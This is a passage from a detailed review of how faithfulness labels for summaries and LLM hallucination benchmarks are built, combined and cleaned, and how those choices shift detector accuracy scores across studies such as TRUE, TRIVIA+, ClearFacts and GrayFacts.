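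Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at under 1% for interviews and at most 4% for reviews. Many of the other changes may be borderline texts that the classifier labelled differently the second time. Switching to the third person may also make a review sound more neutral while still reporting the opinion correctly. For example, "the reviewer loves the headphones" is less enthusiastic than "I love these headphones". The models, which included GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama and Phi, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

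### Omission and coverage

Scoring a summary only on the claims it makes favors summaries that say little. Suppose an article contains ten important facts. One summary states two of them correctly. Another states eight correctly and adds one unsupported claim.

| | Two claims | Nine claims |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of claims supported) | 100% | 89% |
| Coverage (share of important facts stated) | 20% | 80% |
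| F1 | 33% | 84% |
| Label if one unsupported claim is enough to fail | Faithful | Unfaithful |

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured precision and the share of relevant facts stated for six LLMs that explained strategic decisions in Formula 1 races. The task is not summarisation, but the race data provide a complete list of the facts each explanation should include. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision (0.887) but stated only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1 score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lower precision (0.815) but stated 84% of the facts and had the highest F1 score.

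The reversal is smaller than it looks, because Grok's precision was only 0.001 higher than GPT-5.5's, and in English Grok had the highest F1 of all six models. The underlying point holds regardless of the rankings, since any model can reach perfect precision by stating a single safe fact. When Santillana told five of the models to include every fact they could support, average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

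Coverage is harder to measure for ordinary documents because someone has to decide which facts matter. Asking people which summary they prefer is not a substitute. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that people may favour fluent summaries even when those summaries leave out too much.

A coverage score also counts all missing facts equally, unless someone weights them. In the drug example, leaving out the strokes would lower the score no more than leaving out any other fact on the list. Coverage therefore shows how much a summary leaves out, but finding omissions that create a false belief requires a separate check.

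### How labelling rules treat emphasis

Guidelines most often name the shifts that change what a sentence asserts. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives LLM judges a checklist with six questions on certainty, including whether the summary omits words such as "may" or presents speculation as fact. VeriGray's classes do not mention hedges, but its definitions would class the dulaglutide summary as fabricated, because the trial does not entail that the drug is safe. They would class the heart-attack summary as explicitly supported.

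Omitting information usually doesn't count as unfaithful, and it didn't under Tang and colleagues' guidelines. Whether losing context counts is less settled. Koupaee and colleagues labelled some sentences ambiguous rather than unfaithful, and put 34% of these in a group of context-related types.

*Extractive is not Faithful* shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Its 1,600 summaries came from 16 systems that only copied text from news articles, so no system could invent a fact. Annotators looked for pronouns and linking words that had lost or changed their meaning, and for anything else that might mislead. One summary could have misled readers into thinking that a group of football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

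At most 81 summaries (5%) would fail if the only errors counted were those the researchers considered not entailed by the article, such as the changed "that" in the Everest summary. When every problem counted, including pronouns with no clear reference, 484 (30%) failed. Another annotator might consider many of the extra failures poor writing rather than unfaithfulness.

The remaining category, "other misleading information", left most of the decision to the annotators. At least one annotator flagged 149 summaries and both flagged 79, so requiring agreement nearly halved the number. Zhang, Wan and Bansal tested five automatic measures, all from 2022 or earlier, and none had a correlation above 0.12 with these labels.

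Agreement varies widely across studies of emphasis and partial support. The table includes *SciZoom* (2026), in which two annotators checked 223 LLM-written statements of research papers' contributions.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Whether conclusions were generalised, under fixed rules about wording | 0.79–0.95 (kappa) |
| Zhang, Wan and Bansal | Whether a summary misled in some other way | About 0.67 (kappa, calculated from the counts above) |
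| *SciZoom* | Whether a paper supported a statement fully, partly or not at all | 0.50 (kappa) |
| Belem and colleagues | Which of two texts sounded more certain, on a five-point scale | 0.25 (alpha) |

The coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the scales and materials differ, and the 0.67 is inflated, because annotators reconsidered any summary that only their partner had flagged. Still, people agreed most when the rules referred to visible features such as tense. But a rule about tense also catches harmless changes, like the one in the bariatric surgery summary. In *SciZoom*, every disagreement was between full and partial support, mostly over imprecise numbers, so a yes-or-no label would have forced the annotators to settle the cases they disagreed on.

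A workable guideline would treat a change of scope or certainty as unfaithful if it alters what the source claims, and would include examples showing that a change of tense alone is acceptable. Annotators would score coverage separately. For other shifts, they could fail a summary only if they wrote down the false belief a typical reader would form and pointed to the source passage that contradicts it. The heart-attack summary would fail this test and the parking summary would pass. Annotators would still disagree about some cases, but their written reasons would show whether they disagreed about what the source says or about what a reader would believe.

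## How several judgements become one label

A benchmark's rule for combining several people's verdicts into one label has little effect on clear cases but often determines the label in disputed ones.

### Combining annotators

Suppose three annotators judge a disputed summary, and each independently has a 30% chance of objecting. The summary fails 66% of the time if one objection is enough, 22% if at least two annotators must object (a majority vote), and 3% if all three must. The table also includes a sound summary, to which each annotator wrongly objects 5% of the time, and a summary with a clear error that each annotator catches 80% of the time.

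| Chance that each annotator objects | Fails on one objection | Fails on two | Fails on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (sound summary) | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 30% (disputed summary) | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 80% (clear error) | 99% | 90% | 51% |

A majority vote handles the first and last rows well because it cancels out individual mistakes. If one objection is enough to fail a summary, 14% of sound summaries fail, and if all three annotators must object, about half of the clear errors pass. The disputed summary may have no correct label. If 30% of competent readers object to a statement, its label depends on how much weight the rule gives their objection.

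The label also depends on the number of annotators. With eleven annotators instead of three, the disputed summary fails 98% of the time if one objection is enough and 8% of the time by majority vote. A team that fails summaries on any objection will therefore report more unfaithful summaries if it hires more annotators.

These figures assume independent judgements. Annotators who trained together tend to object to the same summaries, which makes the differences between the columns smaller. If all three always agreed, the disputed summary would fail 30% of the time under every rule.

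### Combining sentences

If each sentence has a 5% chance of being flagged as unsupported, 34% of eight-sentence summaries fail under the usual rule that one flagged sentence fails the whole summary. If the rule allowed one flagged sentence, only 6% would fail. If it required only half of the sentences to pass, almost none would fail.

When several annotators judge several sentences, the order in which researchers combine the judgements also matters. Suppose three annotators each object to a different sentence of a three-sentence summary. If the researchers first take a majority vote on each sentence, every sentence passes by two votes to one and the summary is labelled faithful. If they first work out each annotator's verdict on the whole summary, all three annotators have found an error and the summary is unanimously labelled unfaithful.

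The difference can be large. Suppose that three annotators each flag any given sentence of an eight-sentence summary 5% of the time, again independently.

| Rule | Summaries labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each sentence, then every sentence must pass | 6% |
| Each annotator's verdict on the whole summary, then a majority vote | 26% |
| Any objection to any sentence | 71% |

Voting on each sentence before labelling the whole summary removes most careless flags, since two annotators rarely make the same slip on the same sentence. But it also discards real errors that only one annotator noticed, and annotators have more chances to notice different errors in longer summaries.

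### The rules in published benchmarks

In *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues converted eleven datasets to yes-or-no labels to test detectors on all of them. They argued that a binary label makes datasets easier to combine and suits applications that filter out unfaithful text. The summarization datasets contained judgements collected in different ways, so their conversions differ.

| Dataset | Judgements used | Rule for "faithful" | Share faithful |
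|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Three experts score the summary from 1 to 5 | All three give 5 | 81.6% |
| QAGS (two sets of articles) | Three people judge each sentence | A majority accepts every sentence | 48.1% and 48.5% |
| FRANK | Three people judge each sentence | A majority accepts every sentence | 33.2% |
| Maynez and colleagues' data | Three people judge the summary | A majority finds no hallucination | 10.2% |

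When one of three annotators has a small doubt about one sentence, the summary fails in SummEval but passes in QAGS. In SummEval, a summary scored 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one scored 1, 1 and 1. SummEval has the strictest rule about dissent, yet it also has by far the highest share of faithful summaries. The datasets cover different systems and articles, so the last column can't show how much each rule affects that share.

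Benchmarks can use different rules to turn the same annotations into labels. For FRANK, *TRUE* first takes the majority judgement on each sentence, whereas Laban and colleagues count how many annotators found no error in the whole summary. If each annotator objected to a different sentence, the summary would be labelled faithful in *TRUE* but unfaithful in Laban and colleagues' benchmark.

TRIVIA+, a benchmark from May 2026, applies a strict rule at several stages. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues introduced it in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. It contains answers to questions about supplied documents, not summaries, but the annotation task was similar. Annotators marked each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (for remarks that make no relevant claim).

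For about a third of the data, two annotators judged each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and if there was still no three-to-one majority, another two joined. For the rest, the team used a statistical model of annotators' error rates to identify and drop the weakest, and had three people judge everything. The majority vote decided each sentence's label, and the strictest of these became the label of the whole answer.

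Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The document supports the dates and the description of the battle as a turning point, but does not mention the "over 50,000 casualties" in the second sentence. The whole answer is therefore unfaithful, even though the other two sentences are supported and the casualty figure is arguably true, since historians' estimates are often around 50,000.

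The guidelines also told annotators that if several labels fit equally well, they should choose "contradicted" over "not mentioned", and "not mentioned" over "supported". An annotator torn between passing and failing a sentence therefore had to fail it, and this counted the same as any other vote to fail. Of the 3,224 answers, 35% were labelled unfaithful, but this does not estimate how often models make errors in general, because the researchers selected questions that were likely to produce them.

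After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, agreeing pairs would have been right about 92% of the time with two labels to choose from, and should have been right even more often with four. So some mistakes were probably shared, which limits how much adding votes helps. Fleiss's kappa was 0.46 on the items with three votes.

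The final labels don't distinguish answers that split the annotators from unanimous ones, although the split answers were harder for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When asked to judge the answers, the model matched 74.9% of the final labels. Its accuracy fell to 70.7% when the researchers replaced 15% of the labels with the verdicts of outvoted annotators, and to 66.4% when they instead flipped 15% at random. The smaller drop implies that the model had agreed with the majority on only about 64% of the disputed items whose labels the researchers changed. Chen and colleagues also release the sentence labels, so other researchers can at least combine them differently.

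### Whether annotators follow the strict rule

The strict rule is easy to apply when people have judged each sentence. But many datasets contain only an overall verdict, so their users have to trust that annotators failed any summary with even one unsupported sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether annotators did this.

Five open-weight models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, judged every summary sentence in four benchmarks. Each summary was then scored by the minimum of its sentence verdicts, which is 1 only if every sentence passes, and by their average, which gives partial credit. If annotators had followed the strict rule that every sentence must pass, their labels should correlate more closely with the minimum. If they had passed summaries that were mostly right, the average should correlate with their labels at least as closely as the minimum does.

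The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge. It also covers a manual check of "suspicious" summaries, which are labelled faithful even though all five judges flagged at least one sentence.

| | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,017 | 644 | 563 | 20,000 |
| Correlation with minimum | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Correlation with average | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
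| Judges for which the average fitted better | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Suspicious share of texts labelled faithful | 2% | 40% | 7% | 14% |
| Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful | 10 of 13 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 24 of 27 |

For the manual check, one of the researchers reviewed up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. One confirmed error credits a football team with wins over both Arsenal and West Brom, but the article reports only the win over West Brom. Another is "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which was left over from the web page. An annotator could reasonably have ignored this unwanted text because it makes no claim about the article's subject.

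One objection to the correlations is that a judge's mistakes affect the minimum more than the average. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a sound three-sentence summary, the minimum drops from 1 to 0, but the average drops only to 0.67. The average could therefore fit the labels better even if annotators had followed the strict rule perfectly.

The two measures are also close to begin with. Suppose that summaries have M sentences, each faithful with probability p, and that both the annotators and the judge are perfectly strict and accurate. The minimum then has a correlation of 1 with the labels. Zhang and colleagues show that the squared correlation for the average is

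M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

With three sentences and p = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95. A few mistakes by the judge are enough to reverse such a small difference.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and calculated how often a judge could err before the average would overtake the minimum under strict labelling. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, they found the minimum should stay ahead at any error rate below 50%. They then labelled the sentences of 100 randomly chosen summaries by hand and estimated that the judges' error rates ranged from 10% to 29%. Every judge's estimated rate was below the limit for every benchmark.

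This reply is weaker than it looks for the two AggreFact benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues write that the confidence intervals also lie below the limits, but their appendix shows intervals on AggreFact-CNN that reach 22% to 26%, above the limit of 17.5%. On AggreFact-Other, three of the five intervals extend past the limit. The calculation also assumes that judges make both kinds of mistake equally often and that errors in neighbouring sentences are unrelated.

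The strongest evidence for averaging comes from HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, where the average fitted better for all five judges. A more serious problem is that no annotator gave HaluEval's labels. Its makers assumed that the reference summaries published with news articles were faithful, then had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions. The confirmed errors in HaluEval are therefore useful evidence that its labels are unreliable, but they can't show how people form an overall verdict.

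AggreFact-Other consists mainly of answers to questions, which software often split into fragments. In the hand-labelled sample, 54% of the units were too unclear to judge. Only about 4% of the remaining texts mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and the minimum and the average can differ only on these. For two of the five judges, an even more lenient rule, which passes a text if any sentence passes, fitted the labels best. Annotators are unlikely to have worked that way, so the judges were probably flagging fragments by mistake.

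That leaves AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, where the average fitted better for three of the five judges and the differences were mostly small. For some of their labels, annotators marked individual errors and the benchmarks' makers combined these strictly, so there was no overall impression to average. A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows that small differences don't rule out averaging either. On AggreFact-CNN, a gap of only 0.03 could arise if 60% of the labels came from people who passed summaries that were mostly faithful.

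They also repeated the test on single sentences, where the human labels are more direct. A model split 4,903 sentences from Tang and colleagues' dataset and 5,367 from MSumBench into about five claims each. The average again fitted the human labels better than the minimum, this time for every judge on both datasets.

All five judges flagged at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that Tang and colleagues' annotators had passed, and in 9.8% of those in MSumBench. Zhang and colleagues checked ten of these flagged sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in nine of the twenty. One cites Resolution 20-0386 when the source has 21-0386. Another says a resolution passed with "unanimous support", but the source reports only that "the ayes have it". If the samples are representative, roughly 5% of the sentences labelled faithful contain such an error. The same check suggests that the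 judges raised many false alarms even when all five agreed, which would again hurt the minimum more than the average.

Even accurate judges could not show why annotators pass flawed summaries. Annotators may notice an error and decide that the rest of the summary makes up for it, as "averaging" implies, or they may miss the error. If an annotator independently notices each error 60% of the time, a summary with one error fails 60% of the time and a summary with three errors fails 94% of the time. The labels would then follow the share of faulty sentences, even though the annotator applied the strict rule to every error they noticed.

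Researchers could distinguish a more lenient convention from label error by asking the same people for sentence labels and an overall verdict. An annotator who flags a sentence but still passes the summary is using the more lenient convention, and clearer instructions should help. If the annotator flags nothing in a summary that contains an unsupported statement, the label is an error, and annotators need more time or tools that point to the relevant passage. Until someone does this, the manual checks are the most convincing part of the study. They show that some summaries labelled faithful contain unsupported statements, so a detector can be marked wrong for finding them.

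### Labels with more than one answer

All the rules so far assume that each annotator has one answer. An annotator who sees both meanings of the sentence about Merkel, Trump and Brexit may think "faithful" and "unfaithful" are equally defensible, but can tick only one.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. They compare a forced choice, in which the annotator picks one option, with a response set, in which the annotator selects every option they consider reasonable. With a response set, the possible answers are "faithful", "unfaithful" and both.

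When annotators must choose one label, their votes don't record whether they also found the other label reasonable, and collecting more votes doesn't recover that information. Suppose six of ten annotators label a sentence "unfaithful" and four label it "faithful". If each annotator found only their chosen label reasonable, 40% accept the sentence as faithful. If three of the six also found "faithful" reasonable, 70% do. Under a rule that at least half of the annotators must find "faithful" acceptable, the sentence fails in the first case and passes in the second, even though the votes are identical.

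Forcing a choice between "faithful" and "unfaithful" can also rank a worse detector above a better one. Suppose annotators consider 80 of 100 summaries clear and find both answers reasonable for the other 20, which they happen to label "faithful". Detector A agrees with them on which answers are reasonable for every summary, but picks "unfaithful" for those 20 when it has to choose one. Detector B gets ten of the clear summaries wrong and picks "faithful" for the 20. Measured against the annotators' labels, B scores 90% and A scores 80%.

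| | Agreement on forced choices | Agreement on response sets |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80% | 100% |
| Detector B | 90% | 90% |

The forced choices favour B, although A shares the annotators' view of every summary and B is wrong about ten of them.

To see whether this happens in practice, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks. They chose the best judge by its agreement with forced choices, then measured how well it did two practical jobs: matching people's decisions about which texts to block, and estimating how many texts had a given property. This judge was up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets.

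A preprint of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail on an experiment with eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models judged qualities such as factual consistency, relevance and toxicity, using data from sources including SummEval and QAGS. The researchers gave each model both kinds of question, ten times per item.

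The models differed widely in how they chose when both answers seemed reasonable. When judging the fluency of SummEval summaries, models that had chosen the negative answer would also accept the positive one about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one measure of agreement with people's forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On other tasks, the same model ranked first on both measures.

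The experiment collected no response sets from people, which is an important gap. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed various rates at which people who had chosen the negative answer would also accept the positive one. They took the range of these rates from the models. When the assumed rate was below about 20–30%, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full split of votes instead of the majority answer, selected judges almost as well as response sets did. How much forced choices distort the ranking of faithfulness detectors therefore depends on how often human annotators find both answers reasonable, which the study did not measure. The 31% is also the largest gap across several kinds of task, so it is not an estimate for faithfulness.

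The mathematical point does not depend on these assumptions. Keeping the full split of votes is better than keeping only the majority answer, but readers still can't tell from a six-to-four split whether the annotators disagreed with one another or were each undecided.

Response sets are most useful for sentences with two readings and less suitable when annotators are unsure which standard applies. If the guidelines didn't cover true additions, an annotator could select both answers for the summary about Jack Nicklaus's six Masters wins, but adding one line to the guidelines would settle that case for everyone. Guerdan and colleagues likewise recommend fully specifying the task wherever possible and collecting response sets only where it isn't. For example, the guidelines could add a "maybe" option and explain exactly when to use it.

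### When the user needs a yes or no

Labels that allow two answers postpone the decision about a disputed summary. A newsroom that checks summaries automatically still has to publish each one or hold it back. If 800 of its 1,000 summaries are clearly faithful, 120 are clearly unfaithful and 80 could be either, it can publish the 80, hold them back, or pay an editor to read them. VeriGray's users face the same choice with its separate classes for true additions and ambiguous sentences.

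Guerdan and colleagues handle this with a cut-off, which they describe as a policy choice. A text counts as having a property if at least a chosen share of annotators would accept that answer. A hospital might pass a summary only if nearly every annotator finds "faithful" reasonable, while someone skimming the news might accept half. This is an advantage over a forced choice, in which each annotator decides privately and the user can't change the decision later. But a benchmark with an adjustable cut-off no longer gives a single accuracy score, and two teams could each report accuracy at the cut-off that suits their detector.

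If a detector earns full marks whenever its selection includes an answer the annotators accepted, it can get a perfect score by always selecting both "faithful" and "unfaithful". Guerdan and colleagues' preferred measure avoids this by comparing each option separately and penalising any difference. For a clearly faithful summary, selecting both answers gives a squared error of 1, and selecting only "unfaithful" gives 2.

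Collecting the labels also takes more work, since annotators who have found one answer must then consider whether a second is defensible. For existing datasets, the preprint suggests doing less work by collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, then using it to estimate how the two relate in the rest of the data. A sample of 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. But the researchers assumed that this relationship was the same for every item in a task, and for faithfulness it may not be. An annotator who rejects a plausible inference may well find "faithful" reasonable too, which is unlikely when the problem is a wrong date.

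Annotators will also disagree about when both answers are reasonable, as the linguists in Koupaee and colleagues' study disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous. If two annotators select "faithful" and a third selects both answers, the researchers still have to decide whether one person's doubt is enough to change the label.

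## What happens to detection accuracy when disputed items are kept, corrected or removed

A researcher who suspects that some of a benchmark's labels are wrong or debatable can keep them all, correct some of them, or remove the items. This choice can change a detector's score by more than ten points, even though the detector's outputs stay the same.

### Random label errors

Suppose that a detector judges a share A of summaries correctly and that a share e of the labels is wrong, with no connection between the two kinds of mistake. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the detector matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong:

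measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = A − e(2A − 1)

A detector that is right 95% of the time scores 86% if 10% of the labels are wrong at random (0.95 − 0.10 × 0.90). More accurate detectors lose more points, so a perfect one drops to 90% while one that guesses stays at 50%. A detector with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%, which shrinks the gap between it and the 95% detector from 5 points to 4. Random label errors do not reverse the order of two detectors on average, but they make detectors with similar accuracy harder to tell apart on a small test set.

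Anyone who knows e, the share of labels that are wrong, can calculate the true accuracy as A = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). The result is sensitive to e. A measured accuracy of 86% implies a true accuracy of 95% if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 90% if 5% are.

Label errors lower balanced accuracy more when unfaithful summaries are rare. An example is a set of 1,000 summaries, 100 of them unfaithful, with 5% of the labels in each class flipped.

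| | Labelled unfaithful | Labelled faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Really unfaithful | 95 | 5 |
| Really faithful | 45 | 855 |

A perfect detector flags 95 of the 140 summaries labelled unfaithful (68%) and passes 855 of the 860 labelled faithful (99%). Its plain accuracy is 95%, but its balanced accuracy is 84%. If 6% of the summaries were actually unfaithful instead of 10%, its balanced accuracy would be 77%.

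Nearly all of this damage comes from the 45 faithful summaries that annotators wrongly failed. If their only mistake had been to overlook 20 of the 100 unfaithful summaries, the perfect detector would match all 80 "unfaithful" labels and 900 of the 920 "faithful" ones, for a balanced accuracy of 99%. When unfaithful summaries are rare, wrongly failing a small share of the faithful ones distorts this measure far more than missing a larger share of the unfaithful ones.

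### Errors that labels and detectors share

The calculation changes if the detector tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators. If s is the share of summaries that both get wrong, measured accuracy is A − e + 2s. The score is too high whenever the detector repeats more than half of the label errors. Suppose the detector is right 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong. It scores 82% if the errors are independent, 90% if it repeats half of the label errors, and 100% if it repeats them all.

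A detector that has learned from the same kind of labels as those in the test is likely to share their errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied 640 items from four of the datasets in *TRUE*, including Maynez and colleagues' summaries. They combined the verdicts of GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Where the combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either one.

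Against the new labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the team had trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%. In a ranking of nine detectors by a related measure, it dropped from second place to eighth.

The published error rates imply that about 84 of the 640 original labels were wrong. The changes in accuracy suggest that DeBERTa-v3 gave the same wrong label in roughly 50 of these cases and GPT-4 in roughly 10. DeBERTa-v3 seems to have learned the annotators' habit of rejecting too many summaries. Of the mislabeled items, 58% were consistent, but the model classified only 36% as consistent.

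GPT-4's new score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used GPT-4 to help choose which labels to recheck. An error that the annotators and both models shared would have stayed in the data, and GPT-4's wrong answer would have been scored as correct. But scores also rose for models that weren't used to choose the items. GPT-4o went from 74% to 83%, and the unrelated Mistral 7B from 62% to 68%.

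### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) both corrected and removed items in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They drew 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 benchmarks, with equal numbers labelled supported and unsupported. Roughly a quarter came from summarisation datasets, and the rest included answers to questions and scientific claims.

Four LLMs first judged every statement and gave their reasoning. At least one LLM disagreed with the label on about 40% of the items. Another model then checked whether the reasoning was complete, coherent and sound, which left 344 items for people to inspect. Two of the researchers read each item and the model's reasoning, and recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable.

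An item counted as mislabelled if both annotators accepted the reasoning and saw nothing debatable, and as a model error if both rejected the reasoning and saw nothing debatable. All other items counted as ambiguous. After cases where the two annotators' answers conflicted were reviewed, there were 117 mislabelled items, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors. Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items and kept them in a set of 1,590 items called ClearFacts. They put the ambiguous items in a separate set, GrayFacts, with their original labels.

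The table gives macro F1 for some of the nine ranked detectors. MiniCheck is a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this task, and o1 is a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Detector | Before cleaning (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
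| R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

Every score rose, but o1 gained 12.7 points and MiniCheck only 7.8, so MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. The published scores do not separate the effect of correcting labels from that of removing items, but treating macro F1 as if it were plain accuracy gives a rough estimate.

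| Treatment | o1 | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all items and labels | 72.7 | 73.4 |
| Correct the 117, keep the 159 | About 78 | About 77 |
| Remove the 159, leave the 117 uncorrected | About 79 | About 78 |
| Correct and remove | 85.4 | 81.2 |

On this estimate, each step contributes about half of o1's gain, and either one alone would probably have put o1 ahead of MiniCheck. But the margins in the middle rows are under 2 points, which is too small to be sure of with an estimate this rough.

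o1's score of 9.4 on GrayFacts is surprisingly low. If these items had no right answer and their labels were arbitrary, a detector should match about half of them. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently from one another, but that would also push scores towards chance, not far below it.

The selection of items is a better explanation. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of four LLMs had rejected its label. Two of the four were OpenAI models, so o1 would often have rejected the same labels. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of their ranking to avoid bias, but the selection still raises or lowers the scores of other models that judge similarly. MiniCheck may score higher on GrayFacts only because its judgments are less like those of the four.

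The original annotators also judged the ambiguous items by a stricter standard than o1 did. In the three largest categories of GrayFacts, o1 called between 81% and 87% of the statements supported, but it matched so few of the labels that most of those labels must have been "unsupported". When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, o1 called only 53% to 60% of the same statements supported, and its score on ClearFacts rose to 88.7. Examples may therefore help partly by showing a model which standard to apply, as well as by helping it to read more carefully.

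One of the items resembles the summary about Jack Nicklaus's green jackets. A news article uses "United" for Manchester United, and the statement uses the club's nickname, the "Red Devils". Seo and colleagues class this item as one that depends on knowledge. Such items make up 20% of GrayFacts, and a rule about outside knowledge could settle them. Another 30% have an unclear meaning, and 38% depend on incomplete or indirect evidence in the document.

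The two top models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts and 69.2% of GrayFacts, a comparison that does not depend on the labels. Careful judges do seem to disagree more often on the ambiguous items, although selecting items that models had disputed would also lower agreement.

The cleaned scores are probably too high for a related reason. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 items, and on most of them all four models had agreed with the label. If the annotators and the models had all overlooked the same error, the wrong label stayed in ClearFacts, and any detector that also overlooked the error was marked correct. Every 16 such items would add about one point to a detector's accuracy.

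ClearFacts also leaves out much of what detectors have to check in practice. Before the checks described above, Seo and colleagues had an LLM read each statement without its document and discard any that seemed ambiguous or impossible to verify. This removed about 42% of the statements. One of them was "This is not considered overpopulation", which can't be checked on its own but may be clear when read with the sentence before it. In a separate test on 100 statements from each benchmark, the filter rejected 71 of the 100 from each of the two sets that Tang and colleagues had built from interviews and council meetings. Seo and colleagues rightly warn against applying their 16% rate of mislabelled and ambiguous items to the original benchmarks.

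### LLM-first adjudication

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* reports a similar exercise with newer models, limited to summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, checked 235 news summaries from QAGS-C, one of the two QAGS sets, and 1,600 from SummEval for unsupported content. For each summary, they gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words they found, if any.

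Two of the researchers reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree. They checked all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval, and estimated the results for the remaining 142.

| | QAGS-C, original labels | QAGS-C, new labels | SummEval, original labels | SummEval, new labels (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
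| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

The last column can't be right, because the paper also estimates that both models agree with the new label on 92.4% of the SummEval summaries, so each model must score at least that much. Scaling the 100 reviewed cases up to all 242 would give about 94% for GPT-5 Mini and 98% for Gemini. The QAGS-C figures needed no scaling and are consistent with each other.

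The researchers reviewed only the summaries where at least one model disagreed with the original label, which made a rise in the scores very likely. They assumed the label was right on the 194 QAGS-C summaries where both models agreed with it. If ten of those summaries contained an undetected error, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy would return to 86.0%, erasing its gain, and Gemini's would fall to 91.9%.

The reviewers also saw the original label and the reasons and quotations both models had given. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a vote settled the label, and each model had one of the five votes. When both models opposed the original label, the reviewers sided with them in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval.

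In Nahum and colleagues' study, reviewers who could not see the labels sided with the models in only about 27 of 63 disputes over Maynez and colleagues' summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are stronger than the models in that study, and the summaries were different, so the contrast does not prove that the explanations swayed anyone. But explanations can mislead reviewers, since the freelancers in Subbiah and colleagues' study accepted some false objections that GPT-4 had suggested.

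Even unbiased reviewers would have needed a rule for what counts as a hallucination, and these two used their own strict definitions. Gemini alone flagged six QAGS-C summaries, and the reviewers agreed with it on all six. GPT-5 Mini alone passed eleven, and the reviewers disagreed with it on all eleven. Gemini's larger gain may therefore reflect a definition closer to the reviewers' own, as well as better reading. With more lenient reviewers, GPT-5 Mini could have gained more than Gemini.

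The new labels also moved in the opposite direction from those of Seo and colleagues. In QAGS-C, the share labelled unfaithful rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. In the AggreFact-CNN part of Seo and colleagues' data, also made up of news summaries, cleaning cut the number of unsupported items from 47 to 21 and raised the number of supported ones from 47 to 62. Both teams reported that models did better after cleaning, even though Seo and colleagues had mostly found annotators too strict and the other team had mostly found them too lenient.

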